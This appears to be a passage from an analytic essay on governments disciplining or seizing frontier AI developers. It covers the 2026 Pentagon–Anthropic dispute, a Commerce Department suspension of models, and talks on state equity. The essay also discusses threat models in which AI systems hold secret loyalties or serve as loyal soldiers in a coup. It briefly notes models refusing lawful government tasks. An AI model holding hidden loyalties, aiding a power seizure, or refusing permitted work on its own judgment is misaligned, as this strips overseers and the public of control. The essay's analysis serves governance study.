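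A seizure of the laboratory by the leadership requires fewer unlikely events than a rebellion by the developer. A founder would have to surprise the state and then defeat it, while the leadership would only have to use powers it already has. The record since 2018 suggests that the leadership would probably get its way if it acted in time. Seizure might damage the laboratory, but a leader who wanted the capability for surveillance and military command might accept slower progress.

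Merging the leading laboratories would increase the risk. Forethought warns that a single national project would leave nobody outside it with enough expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties. Although a merger would help officials supervise a single founder, it would make their own conduct harder for anyone to monitor.

### The United States in 2026

The American government also tried to discipline a leading AI developer, Anthropic, in 2026. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and the company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

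According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it still refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

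The government could ban Claude but could not quickly do without it, and allowed itself up to six months to replace it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with the company on its newest model, Mythos.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts split over them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026),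 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it.

The Washington majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. These positions are compatible, because a model's training can make it refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from a US public health agency. One judge at the Washington hearing called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies to any developer's model, so banning one supplier does not solve the problem of judging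 the other suppliers' models.

### The June order and the talks on state equity

Anthropic was much quicker to obey the Commerce Department. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the department ordered it to keep foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it would comply but disagreed with the decision.

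The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the department had never before treated remote use of a model as an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the department lifted the order on 30 June, after negotiations and before any court had blocked it. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal officials test future models before release. It also cites a report that the company had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

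US government ownership of AI companies was still only under discussion. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, described talks about OpenAI, with the details still open. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by 6 July, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). The size of a stake would matter less than any special rights attached to it, as ByteDance's golden share shows. Angela Zhang warned that a stake could also weaken oversight.

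### Which checks bind the state as well

By the definition used for Chinese firms, Anthropic acted as an independent power centre in its dispute with the Pentagon. It defied the state on a matter the state cared about and was still surviving in late 2026, although it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But it did not defy the June order, which an American official backed with a plausible threat of punishment, and the official got compliance as fast as Chinese regulators do.

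But afterwards Anthropic could criticise the government publicly and ask a judge to overrule it. Meta and Manus could do neither effectively in China. Even so, American courts are a slow and uncertain check. Lin's ruling came six months after the ban, and the Washington court deferred to the Pentagon on a similar question. Publicity worked faster. Bloomberg published the June order, a secret letter, within four days, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so lawyers could examine its reasoning while it was still in force.

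Other checks bind the state less than they seem to. Competition between developers mostly strengthens the government, since Hegseth could tell Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Anthropic's restrictions on military use are only contractual promises, and the company cannot see whether the Pentagon keeps them. Legislation could bind both sides if it set public standards for blocking a dangerous model and let the developer appeal. Anthropic asked for such a process in its June statement.

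Courts and legislatures also depend on people to carry out their decisions. A company with decisive capability could ignore a judge, and so could a president whose soldiers and officials were loyal AI systems. Checks on either would have to be in place beforehand. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several developers, giving auditors and legislators access to the strongest models, and making sure no one person commands enough autonomous weapons for a coup. American courts and Congress could enforce some of these rules against a president. China has no body outside the Party that could enforce them against the country's leader, although other senior Party members would have good reasons to want them.
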